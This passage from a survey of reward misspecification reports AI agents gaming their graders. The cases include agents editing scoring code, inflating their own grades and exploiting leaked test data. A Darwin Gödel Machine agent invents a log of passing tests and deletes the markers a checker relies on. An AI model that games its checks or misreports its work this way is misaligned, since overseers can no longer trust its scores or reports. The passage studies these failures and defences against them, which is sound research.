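Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made an early systematic attempt at such experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these simulators. Four gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Another four replaced or left out a consideration, for example by rewarding average speed when the aim was a short commute. The ninth measured speed only near a motorway junction. They trained neural networks on each reward, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

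Five of the nine rewards lowered the score on the intended standard, four of them abruptly. One abrupt fall came from the same blocked on-ramp that Laidlaw and colleagues later observed. Small neural networks let the automated cars merge, but networks above a certain size stopped them, which made the average commute much longer. The small networks' results did not predict this, and neither did the correlation between reward and the intended standard, which was positive in most of the cases the team examined, even among runs of fully trained agents.

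Size was not the only form of capability that mattered. In Riverraid, longer training on one reward improved both scores at first and then lowered the intended one. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the reward about the same but lowered the score on the standard. Yet some flawed rewards did no harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points in the original game. (A few agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe.)

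In the insulin experiment, which treatment is better can depend on whose standard is used. The reward measured the patient's medical risk, while the standard measured the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. At the paper's prices of \$1,350 for an emergency visit and \$0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced medical risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might reasonably prefer the treatment that the reward favours.

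Because the researchers chose the network sizes and held each reward fixed, the experiment is good evidence that greater capability can cause the fall. It doesn't show how often real rewards have this problem, since the researchers deliberately built in the flaws.

They also tried to detect bad agents without measuring the standard, by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller agent that people had approved. On the COVID task, one detector ranked a problematic agent above an acceptable one 88.1% of the time, while another did so 45.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and each task had only 10 to 23 agents to classify.

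MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark, separates reward from good behaviour in another way. Agents earn points in text-based games that are annotated for harm, deception and power-seeking. An evaluator can therefore see which kind of behaviour got worse as the points rose, which a single score for good behaviour would not show. The annotations still depend on someone's judgement of what counts as deception or harm, and how much points and good behaviour conflict depends on the games chosen.

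### How far agents can push a learned reward

Developers often train a language model using scores from a reward model, which is itself trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Checking whether people actually prefer the resulting answers would require a huge number of new comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which were used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The experiments then used the smaller models' scores as the reward and measured the quality of the resulting answers with the gold model.

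The experiment applied the reward in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the language model itself. The paper measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

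$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score rises to 1.25 at $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero at $d = 5$. Since the divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the score peaks at about 1,400 answers per question and returns to zero at about 200 billion. A developer using best-of-$n$ could easily pass the peak but would never generate enough answers to lose the whole gain.

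The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it also fitted new data up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score fell more slowly. The size of the language model being optimised made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model and a 1.2-billion-parameter one reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between reward and gold score. This differs from the traffic simulator result, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model needed to discover a new strategy comparable to blocking the on-ramp.

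Developers often subtract a divergence penalty from the reward as a precaution. Here the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though the paper warns that this result may depend on the training settings. The fitted curve suggests that fresh data would help more. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and trained a new reward model for each, the final gold score would rise by $\beta d \log k$. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

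The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the curve had half the error of a simple quadratic fit. Adding a correction for answer length did not solve the overoptimization problem and may have made it worse.

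Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the training comparisons themselves limit the gain. In their model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted divergence and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question, then the gain $\Delta$ over the original model satisfies

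$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The gain depends on $M$ because the comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the data doesn't distinguish between the rest. Even a perfect chooser can therefore gain only as much as the best relevant answer among those $2M$ allows, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ cannot raise this limit, but it can let the reward model's errors do more damage.

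Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model rather than training one. The best gold score grew roughly as predicted. For the smallest reward model, however, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit barely better than $\log M$, with the two curves explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation, respectively. The advantage of the square root was clearer for the larger reward models.

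In these gold-model experiments, the same model labels the training data and judges the results, so the shortfall must come from what the reward model failed to learn. The experiments therefore leave out errors in human judgement. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would be flawed.

### Agents that control their own score

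Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave language models direct control of the reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. In the simplest version of their argument, a model can always award itself the top grade of 1, while honest work earns at most $r < 1$. Claiming the top grade therefore yields at least $1 - r$ more reward than honest work, regardless of the answer's quality.

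One experiment trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the external grading condition, an outside measure set the reward. In the self-grading condition, the model graded its own answer and that grade was the reward. In the third condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure set the reward.

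With self-grading, Llama's reward on summaries approached 1.0, while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. Under external grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Part of this difference in accuracy arose simply because the self-graded reward provided no incentive to write better summaries.

The condition in which self-grades did not affect the reward allows a better estimate of the manipulation. Grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 and the rest is overconfidence that appeared anyway. The inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20, perhaps because those answers are less ambiguous. Manipulation did not always replace doing the task, since Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating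 its grades. The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts and differed only in what set the reward, so the causal evidence is strong for these models and tasks, although few developers would let a model's own grade be its entire reward.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) uses a set-up closer to ordinary practice. Agents tried to improve a machine-learning program in a folder that also contained the code for scoring it. The researchers compared the reported score with a trusted one. Agents changed the scoring code in half of the runs without being told to cheat, but none used the forbidden test data during training. Control runs in which the agent changed nothing produced no false positives.

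The figure of one half pools two types of agent with equal numbers of runs, so it could mean that one type always edited the scoring code and the other never did. Any edit to the main scoring file also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose, and both underlying language models were small and old. When Atinafu and Cohen locked the scoring code, the rate of compromised scores necessarily fell to zero, because the locked system reports the trusted score whatever the agent does. Locking the code protected the scores, but the result doesn't show whether the agents had become more honest. It also lengthened the typical run by 25–31%.

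### Shortcuts that agents could ignore

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) places the shortcut in the data, so agents cannot gain by changing the scoring code. In each of its three tasks, an agent builds a model to predict a column in a table of numbers. In one task, the training data and the public test set contain records from the same sources, such as the same customers. In another, the two sets share near-duplicate records. In the third, the labels are random, so no honest method can predict them better than chance. Exploiting any of these flaws raises the public score without helping on a hidden test set. The first two tasks also contain a real pattern that the agent can learn.

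The team tested seven agents that were at the frontier at the time, with 180 planned runs each. Half the runs included a validity rule, under which gains from leaked, duplicated or overlapping data did not count and the agent should report any such problem. Two model judges read the records and the hidden-test results. On average, they classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The table gives the rates with and without the rule.

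| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the overall drop, and DeepSeek's increase could be chance. The rule often changed what agents wrote about the shortcut without changing what they submitted. In matched runs that the judges classed as hacking both with and without the rule, agents described their method as invalid or questionable 9.7% of the time without the rule and 26.5% of the time with it. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no clear difference, though that test was small.

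The judges were instructed to count both deliberate cheating and ordinary optimisation that exploited the flaw as reward hacking. Without the validity rule, the agents' instructions said that the goal was the best score on the public test. Using what the training data reveals about a known customer would be sensible if the finished system were to serve the same customers, but the evaluator was meant to assess predictions for new ones. The reward and the evaluator therefore measured different constructs, and nobody had told these agents which one mattered. Agents given the rule did not have this excuse, because it explicitly names overlap and duplication. The 54.0% rate with the rule is therefore stronger evidence of misbehaviour than the higher rate without it.

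In their own accounts, the agents named the shortcut or questioned their method in 59.3% of the runs that both judges classed as hacking. They presented the shortcut as a successful technique in 42.7% of these runs and questioned whether the method was valid in only 16.6%.

A low rate can reflect runs with no recorded experiments. Kimi recorded none in 99 of its 178 judged runs, and its rate rises to 46.8% when those runs are excluded. The verdicts are also uncertain, especially on the random-label task, where the two judges agreed least. Each judge matched human annotators on 19 of 25 cases, but the team had deliberately chosen difficult ones.

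The runs with and without the rule used the same task versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the instructions. The overall rate is much harder to generalize to ordinary use, because it was 82.5% on the overlapping-source task but 16.3% on the random-label task. Prasad and colleagues had first given five agents a more realistic research project, training a small language model from scratch, and saw no clear cheating even after adding pressure to succeed. They moved to the tables partly because open-ended projects gave agents so many legitimate ways to keep making small changes. The result shows that agents often take an easy shortcut when one is present, but it doesn't measure how often real projects contain one.

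### Visible tests and hidden tests

An experiment doesn't need a planted shortcut if its test suite covers only part of what a program must do. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

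Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps.

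That last result seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, whose larger agents did worse by the intended standard. This is probably because the SpecBench gap includes ordinary failure. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an agent with limited ability will score lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones even if it isn't gaming them. On a database task, for example, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this case was not deliberate reward hacking, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare. The gap is good evidence that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but weaker evidence that an agent gamed the tests.

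The comparisons across program sizes and models are also correlations, since larger programs and weaker models differ in many other ways. A more direct experiment changed the visible tests while keeping the hidden ones fixed. Adding visible tests of features used together cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on a task to build a C compiler. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. Better coverage seems to help when the agent could do the work but had no incentive to, and may not help when the work is too hard for the agent.

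More searching did not reliably close the gap either. The team ran the agents inside search procedures that generate many versions of a program, including AIDE, which three of the paper's four authors helped create. On the compiler task, one version memorised the answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of them but none of the hidden ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but AIDE selected the version with memorised answers because its visible score was higher.

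## Experiments with agents that evolve by their own scores

A grading error that lets a search procedure keep a compiler with memorised test answers produces only one bad program, but the same error can spread to descendants when the selected program is an agent that writes the next agent. An evolutionary scoring loop makes altered copies of an agent, called variants, and scores each one on a set of tasks. It uses the scores as a reward to decide which variants survive or become parents of the next round, and then repeats the process.

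Researchers in artificial life met this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects their anecdotes. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. After Ofria randomised the inputs, programs evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test.

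### How a grading error becomes an inherited trait

Suppose 100 orchard agents each gather 10 apples per run. One of them also has a habit of using the buggy tile for one extra credit, so it scores 11. Each agent leaves offspring in proportion to its score, and the offspring copy their parent's habits. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it then grows by a tenth in every generation:

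$$\text{ratio after } n \text{ generations} = \tfrac{1}{99}\times 1.1^{\,n}.$$

Half the population has the habit after 49 generations, and 99% has it after 97. In a single evaluation of the original 100 agents, the same bug would have raised the average score by 0.01 apples.

The habit of picking up false credits spreads just as fast even if it makes agents gather less food. An agent that gathers 8 apples and picks up 3 false credits also scores 11. Once its descendants have replaced agents that gather 10 apples and no false credits, the average score is 10% higher and the harvest is 20% lower.

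Random grading errors are less dangerous than systematic ones. If an agent's true score is 10 and it scores 11 by luck, its offspring still score 10 on average, so the advantage disappears when the system measures them. An error caused by something in the agent's code or prompts recurs in every descendant that inherits it. Repeated selection therefore favours systematic errors over random ones.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

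Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impractical for agents built on language models, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with benchmark scores. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It evolves the code around the model, including the agent's tools and working methods, but never changes the model's parameters.

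In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one improvement and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if the agent can still edit code. It adds every working agent to the archive, including those that score worse than their parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA, another self-improving coding agent, which instead has the best-scoring agent write the next version.

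After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in Python, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. Versions of the system without the archive, or with a fixed agent writing all the changes, did worse.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the best evolved agent scored about 7 points lower on the full one. Some drop is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores, and a reader who saw only the 38.0% would overestimate the gain.

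Most of the improvement was nevertheless real coding ability. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as well as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, even though Polyglot had played no part in its selection. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 20.0%. The SWE-bench agent also kept its advantage when the team replaced its language model with a newer one.

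The same loop produced a clear case of reward hacking. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, describes an agent that invented a log of passing tests it had never run. The log stayed in the agent's context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

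Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that would not imitate tool calls. Their system put a marker in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model's own text contained such a marker, the model must have been imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. One variant scored 1.67 out of 2 by detecting and removing imaginary calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had removed the markers from the log despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker could then no longer detect imaginary calls, but the model could still invent tool results.

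The loop favours high scorers as parents, so if the cheating variant could still edit code, it would have been more likely to be chosen than the variant that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues found the problem by reading the recorded code changes. They had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they say that this kind of hacking happened more often when they left it visible. Each agent faced only three tasks, and the case comes from a single run of 150 rounds, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

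An evolving agent can also get worse at something that nobody scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify the resulting faults over generations, though they found no harmful behaviour in their own coding agents. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for such losses in agents that evolve through their model, memory, tools or workflow, and reported that they were widespread, even in agents built on leading models of the time. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and others introduced security flaws through the tools they made and reused. In one example, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds earn good ratings, and starts giving refunds that nobody asked for. The ratings may accurately measure customer satisfaction, but they don't include what the refunds cost the company.

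### When an agent's score says little about its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it often fails. A high-scoring agent's descendants may fail to improve, while those of a lower-scoring agent keep improving.

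They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Big].$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U(a')$ is the true success rate of agent $a'$ on the benchmark. (This form assumes that the search can identify the best agent correctly.) Nobody can know this value in advance, so the system estimates it from all the test results in the clade so far:

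$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

For example, suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks, but its two children pass 12 of 50 each. A's clade has passed 54 of 150, or 36%. Agent B passes 20 of 50, but its children pass 30 and 34, so its clade has passed 84 of 150, or 56%. A search guided by individual scores would prefer A as a parent, while a search guided by clade scores would prefer B.

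On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the score-based measures used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term improvement, while the clade measure reached 0.78 and 0.63. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, because the clade measure uses descendants' results and an agent's own score does not. The clade measure also made the search more efficient. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found an agent that scored 56.7%, higher than either rival's best, with 2.38 times less computing time.

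Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with the exact CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's benchmark performance matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. It covers the search for a high score, whether or not that score measures the right thing. Results from an agent's relatives will dilute a lucky score, but the clade measure may strengthen a grading error that descendants inherit. If an agent finds an exploit and passes it on, every descendant's inflated result will raise the estimate for the whole clade.

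### Whether to freeze the grader

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each keep their benchmark fixed throughout a search. A fixed grader makes progress easier to interpret, but it also gives agents the whole search to find its flaws. Three systems from 2026 try to improve the grader, and they differ in when it may change and what evidence a change requires.

Feng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engine*, want the grader to stay fixed while an agent tries to improve its score, because otherwise an apparent gain could come from a change in the grader. Their system handles open-ended office work that has no answer key. For example, an agent's weekly report that gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data gives 78% would pass a test that only checks whether the file exists, and it could also pass a model judge.

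Reward Engine has three language models draft requirements from the task description and revise them after seeing a few attempts. It turns each requirement into a repeatable check, such as recomputing the completion rate from the data, and stores the evidence behind each verdict. The system then tests these checks on outputs that should pass, outputs with a deliberate error, and near misses. Other language models label these test cases without seeing the checks. If a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair, which must fix at least one failure without breaking any case the grader already handled correctly. It then freezes the grader.

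The agent uses the failed checks to revise its work, and the system chooses among the revision and two other attempts. It keeps the attempt made without the grader's help unless another ranks higher and passes every test that the unaided attempt passes. Defects found in the grader can affect only the next round. Since the language model's parameters never change, the experiments cover revising and selecting outputs rather than breeding agents.

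On 50 office tasks, the share that the system completed successfully in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0%. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of tool-using agents, it rose from 78.4% to 83.7%. The average score on Claw-Eval rose by 2.0 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.2). On the office tasks it rose by 1.2 points, but the interval was −1.6 to 4.0, so the increase could be due to chance. Always delivering the revised output raised the shares completed in all three runs further, to 56.0% and 87.5%, although selection gave a higher average score. Feng and colleagues did not compare the methods with equal compute, and their system makes many more model calls than a single attempt.

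The finished graders avoided reversing the benchmark grader's order for 82.3% of pairs of outputs on the office tasks and 80.5% on Claw-Eval. This is much better than guessing, but an agent trained hard on such a reward would still have many disagreements to exploit. The system may also have seen some of those outputs while building the graders. The repair rule has a similar weakness, because it protects wrong labels as firmly as correct ones, and the labels come from language models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure. The graders also have no check for any requirement that all three drafting models missed.

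The argument for changing the grader more often is that training creates faults that nobody could have tested for at the start. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *EvoRS* that a fixed grader can become useless even if the agent never cheats. As answers improve, their scores bunch together near the top and no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones during training.

EvoRS trains a language model to write and to play characters, and reviews the grader every five training steps. Another language model, the designer, examines recent answers and their scores. If it finds a fault in the grading, it proposes several new graders, which may differ in their criteria, in how they turn each criterion into a score, or in how they combine the scores. For example, when answers contain invented statistics, adding a criterion for factual support may barely lower an otherwise high score, while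 a separate penalty can lower it sharply. The system then runs the old grader and the proposed ones on the same answers. It replaces the old grader only if a new one corrects the fault, leaves the scores of sound answers intact and still separates good answers from bad.

Three outside model judges assessed the results. The writing score rose from 54.9 for the untrained model to 57.0 with EvoRS and 56.5 with the best alternative. The roleplay score rose from 60.9 to 65.7 with EvoRS but fell to 60.0 or lower with all four alternatives. A separate audit checked the writing for known reward-hacking patterns, using categories the designer never saw. These patterns appeared in 7.7% of the untrained model's answers, 6.5% with EvoRS and 10.1% to 14.7% with the alternatives.

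Li and colleagues also took the final grader from an EvoRS run and used it unchanged throughout a new run. If EvoRS worked only because it ended up with a better grader, the new run should have done at least as well. Instead, its writing score was 56.3 and its roleplay score was 60.6, with the roleplay score slightly below the untrained model's. The grader that suited the model late in training was apparently a poor guide early on. The roleplay result is strong evidence for revising the grader, though only for these tasks. The writing differences are under a point, and the team did not test agents that use tools.

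EvoRS relies on a language model to decide what counts as a fault in the grader, so that model's mistakes could mislead both the grader and the agent. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from the University of Cambridge, describes a system (RQGM) that requires outside evidence before it replaces a grader. RQGM builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine but lets the graders evolve alongside the agents. It divides the search into epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen grader scores all the agents, while the system breeds rival graders and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. Depending on the task, the anchor may contain mathematical proofs that people have graded, or software changes that people have accepted or rejected.

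At the end of an epoch, the system compares the graders on a cautious estimate of their accuracy, near the bottom of the range that the results make plausible. A candidate that got 9 of 10 examples right would therefore rank below one that got 80 of 100 right, at about 0.64 against 0.73. If $Q$ is a grader's true score on the anchor and every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth, then choosing the highest estimate guarantees

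$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta.$$

If the estimates are accurate to within 3 percentage points, a replacement grader could be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces, though this guarantee covers only what the anchor tests.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer to supplement the benchmark's own tests. The best RQGM agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with fixed graders. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8% without evolved code at the same low reasoning effort. These figures come from executable tests that were not used in the search, so they are the best evidence that evolving a grader can improve the agent as well as its score.

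The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. Four model reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers by the best RQGM writer, against 21.8% for the writer evolved with a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers came from RQGM, but the gap is similar without it (43.7% against 25.7%). However, the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 1% and 64% of the fixed-reviewer writer's papers. The team showed no papers to human reviewers, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would prefer the RQGM writer's papers.

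On mathematical proofs, the best RQGM agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but it earned full marks less often (48.3% against 55.0%). When RQGM's own grader is excluded, the agent's average falls slightly below the hand-built system's (4.03 against 4.08).

Evolving graders must also be corrected for bias. The reviewer evolved without RQGM accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. After replacing a reviewer, RQGM collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the anchor, somewhat less accurate than the lenient reviewer. Iacob and colleagues conclude that it is equally strict with both, but this follows only if the two groups of papers were equally good, which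 they did not establish.

In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits the grader to what the known answers can measure. Goals such as catching more AI-written papers can take it further, but the anchor then gives less assurance that the change is an improvement. A reader who accepts the need to revise graders may still reject a particular revision, because someone has to decide which new behaviours count as faults. (Some simulated worlds have no fixed goal at all, and the objectives themselves evolve.)

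### Comparing scores from different generations

A revised grader can catch a fault that the old one missed, but scores from before and after the change measure different things. Suppose the orchard's first grader counts only food, and the evaluator later replaces it with one that scores food minus three times damage. The older agent follows policy E from the earlier table, which strips four patches, and the newer agent follows policy D, which strips one.

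| Agent | Food-only grader | Revised grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 10 | −2 |
| Newer | 8 | 5 |

If each generation keeps the score it received at the time, the published scores fall from 10 to 5. With the older agent re-scored on the revised grader, the score rises from −2 to 5. On the food-only grader, it falls from 10 to 8. Scores within each column are comparable because they come from the same grader, but the drop from 10 to 5 mixes the change in the agent with the change in the grader.

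When RQGM replaces a grader, it deletes every score that depended on the old one but keeps results from executable tests, which do not depend on the grader. In a control run without deletion, rankings before and after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or higher, so the new grader had little influence on the search. With deletion, the rankings changed substantially and did not return to the old order, though the leading line of descent survived.

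After the grader is replaced, the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, which avoids work on agents the search may never use again. Where possible, it applies the new grader to saved outputs so that the agent doesn't have to repeat its tasks. If the gap between grader replacements doubles each time, the total re-scoring work is at most twice the search's evaluation budget. Re-scoring all earlier results after every evaluation would make the work grow with the square of the budget.

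Evaluators can regrade saved outputs only if those outputs contain what the new grader needs. If a log records apples but not patches, the evaluator can't tell how much damage an old orchard agent did without running that agent again. Developers who keep only the scores of discarded agents can neither regrade the outputs nor rerun the agents.

Even with complete records, the latest grader may favour recent agents, because the search selected them for scoring well with that grader or a similar one. Iacob and colleagues therefore claim an overall best agent only where a fixed anchor or test exists, as it does for coding. For papers and proofs, they pick the best agent from each epoch, then have a fixed panel of graders compare them. This puts agents from every epoch on the same scale, but a panel that includes a grader from the search still favours the agents that evolved alongside that grader.

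## Simulated worlds with no fixed goal

Even when an evolving coding agent's grader changes, tests or known answers tie the grading to the agent's task. Some researchers instead build simulated worlds with no task, to see what the rules or the inhabitants produce. These worlds have no task reward for an evaluator to disagree with, so evaluators must apply an outside standard to judge how inventive the worlds are or how well their agents behave.

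### Two observers of one orchard

Because Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness as novelty and learnability to an observer, two observers can disagree about the same system. Suppose the orchard agents keep a rulebook for sharing apples and add one clause every season that nobody could have guessed. An observer who has read the first $t$ editions will miss $T-t$ clauses of edition $T$, so the prediction error is

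$$\ell(t,T) = T - t.$$

The system is novel because the observer's prediction error grows as $T$ moves further ahead, and learnable because the error shrinks as the observer reads more editions. Another observer records only the harvest, which is 10 apples every season. That observer's error is always zero, so it never grows with $T$, and the system is not open-ended for that observer.

Both observers are right about what they measure, but neither measures whether the agents behave well. The rulebook would be just as open-ended if every new clause described another way to rob newcomers.

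### A vision model in place of a person

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as the observer. Its method, ASAL, searches for simulations that would keep a human viewer interested. ASAL uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, to turn each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar lists, and earlier research suggests that similarity measured this way often resembles people's sense of similarity.

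If $z_T$ is CLIP's list for a picture of the world at time $T$, ASAL scores the world by

$$\mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\,\langle z_T, z_{T'}\rangle\Big].$$

The method compares the picture at each moment with the most similar earlier picture, then averages those similarities over time. A low average means that the world keeps producing pictures unlike any before. A world that alternates between two pictures scores badly because every later picture has an exact match in the past. The score measures novelty but not learnability, so a television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels could do well on it, although it does not meet the definition from Hughes and colleagues.

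Kumar's team applied the score to all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata, which are grids of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Conway's Game of Life, the best known of these, ranked in the top 5%. That is some evidence that the score tracks human interest, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 worlds.

Changing the representation can reverse the judgement of whether a world keeps producing something new. When a small pattern glides across an empty grid, it keeps occupying new cells, so comparing pixels shows little overlap with earlier pictures, even though comparing shapes shows the same object every time. Kumar and colleagues observed a conflict of this kind. When they traced the worlds in CLIP's representation, the one picked by a pixel-based search soon settled down, while the one picked using CLIP kept changing, even more than the Game of Life.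 However, this comparison favours CLIP because it measures change in CLIP's own representation.

ASAL uses CLIP both to evaluate simulated worlds and to select them, so CLIP's score acts as a reward. If CLIP scores some kind of picture too highly, a search through 262,144 candidates is likely to find worlds that produce it.

### Agents told to choose their own goals

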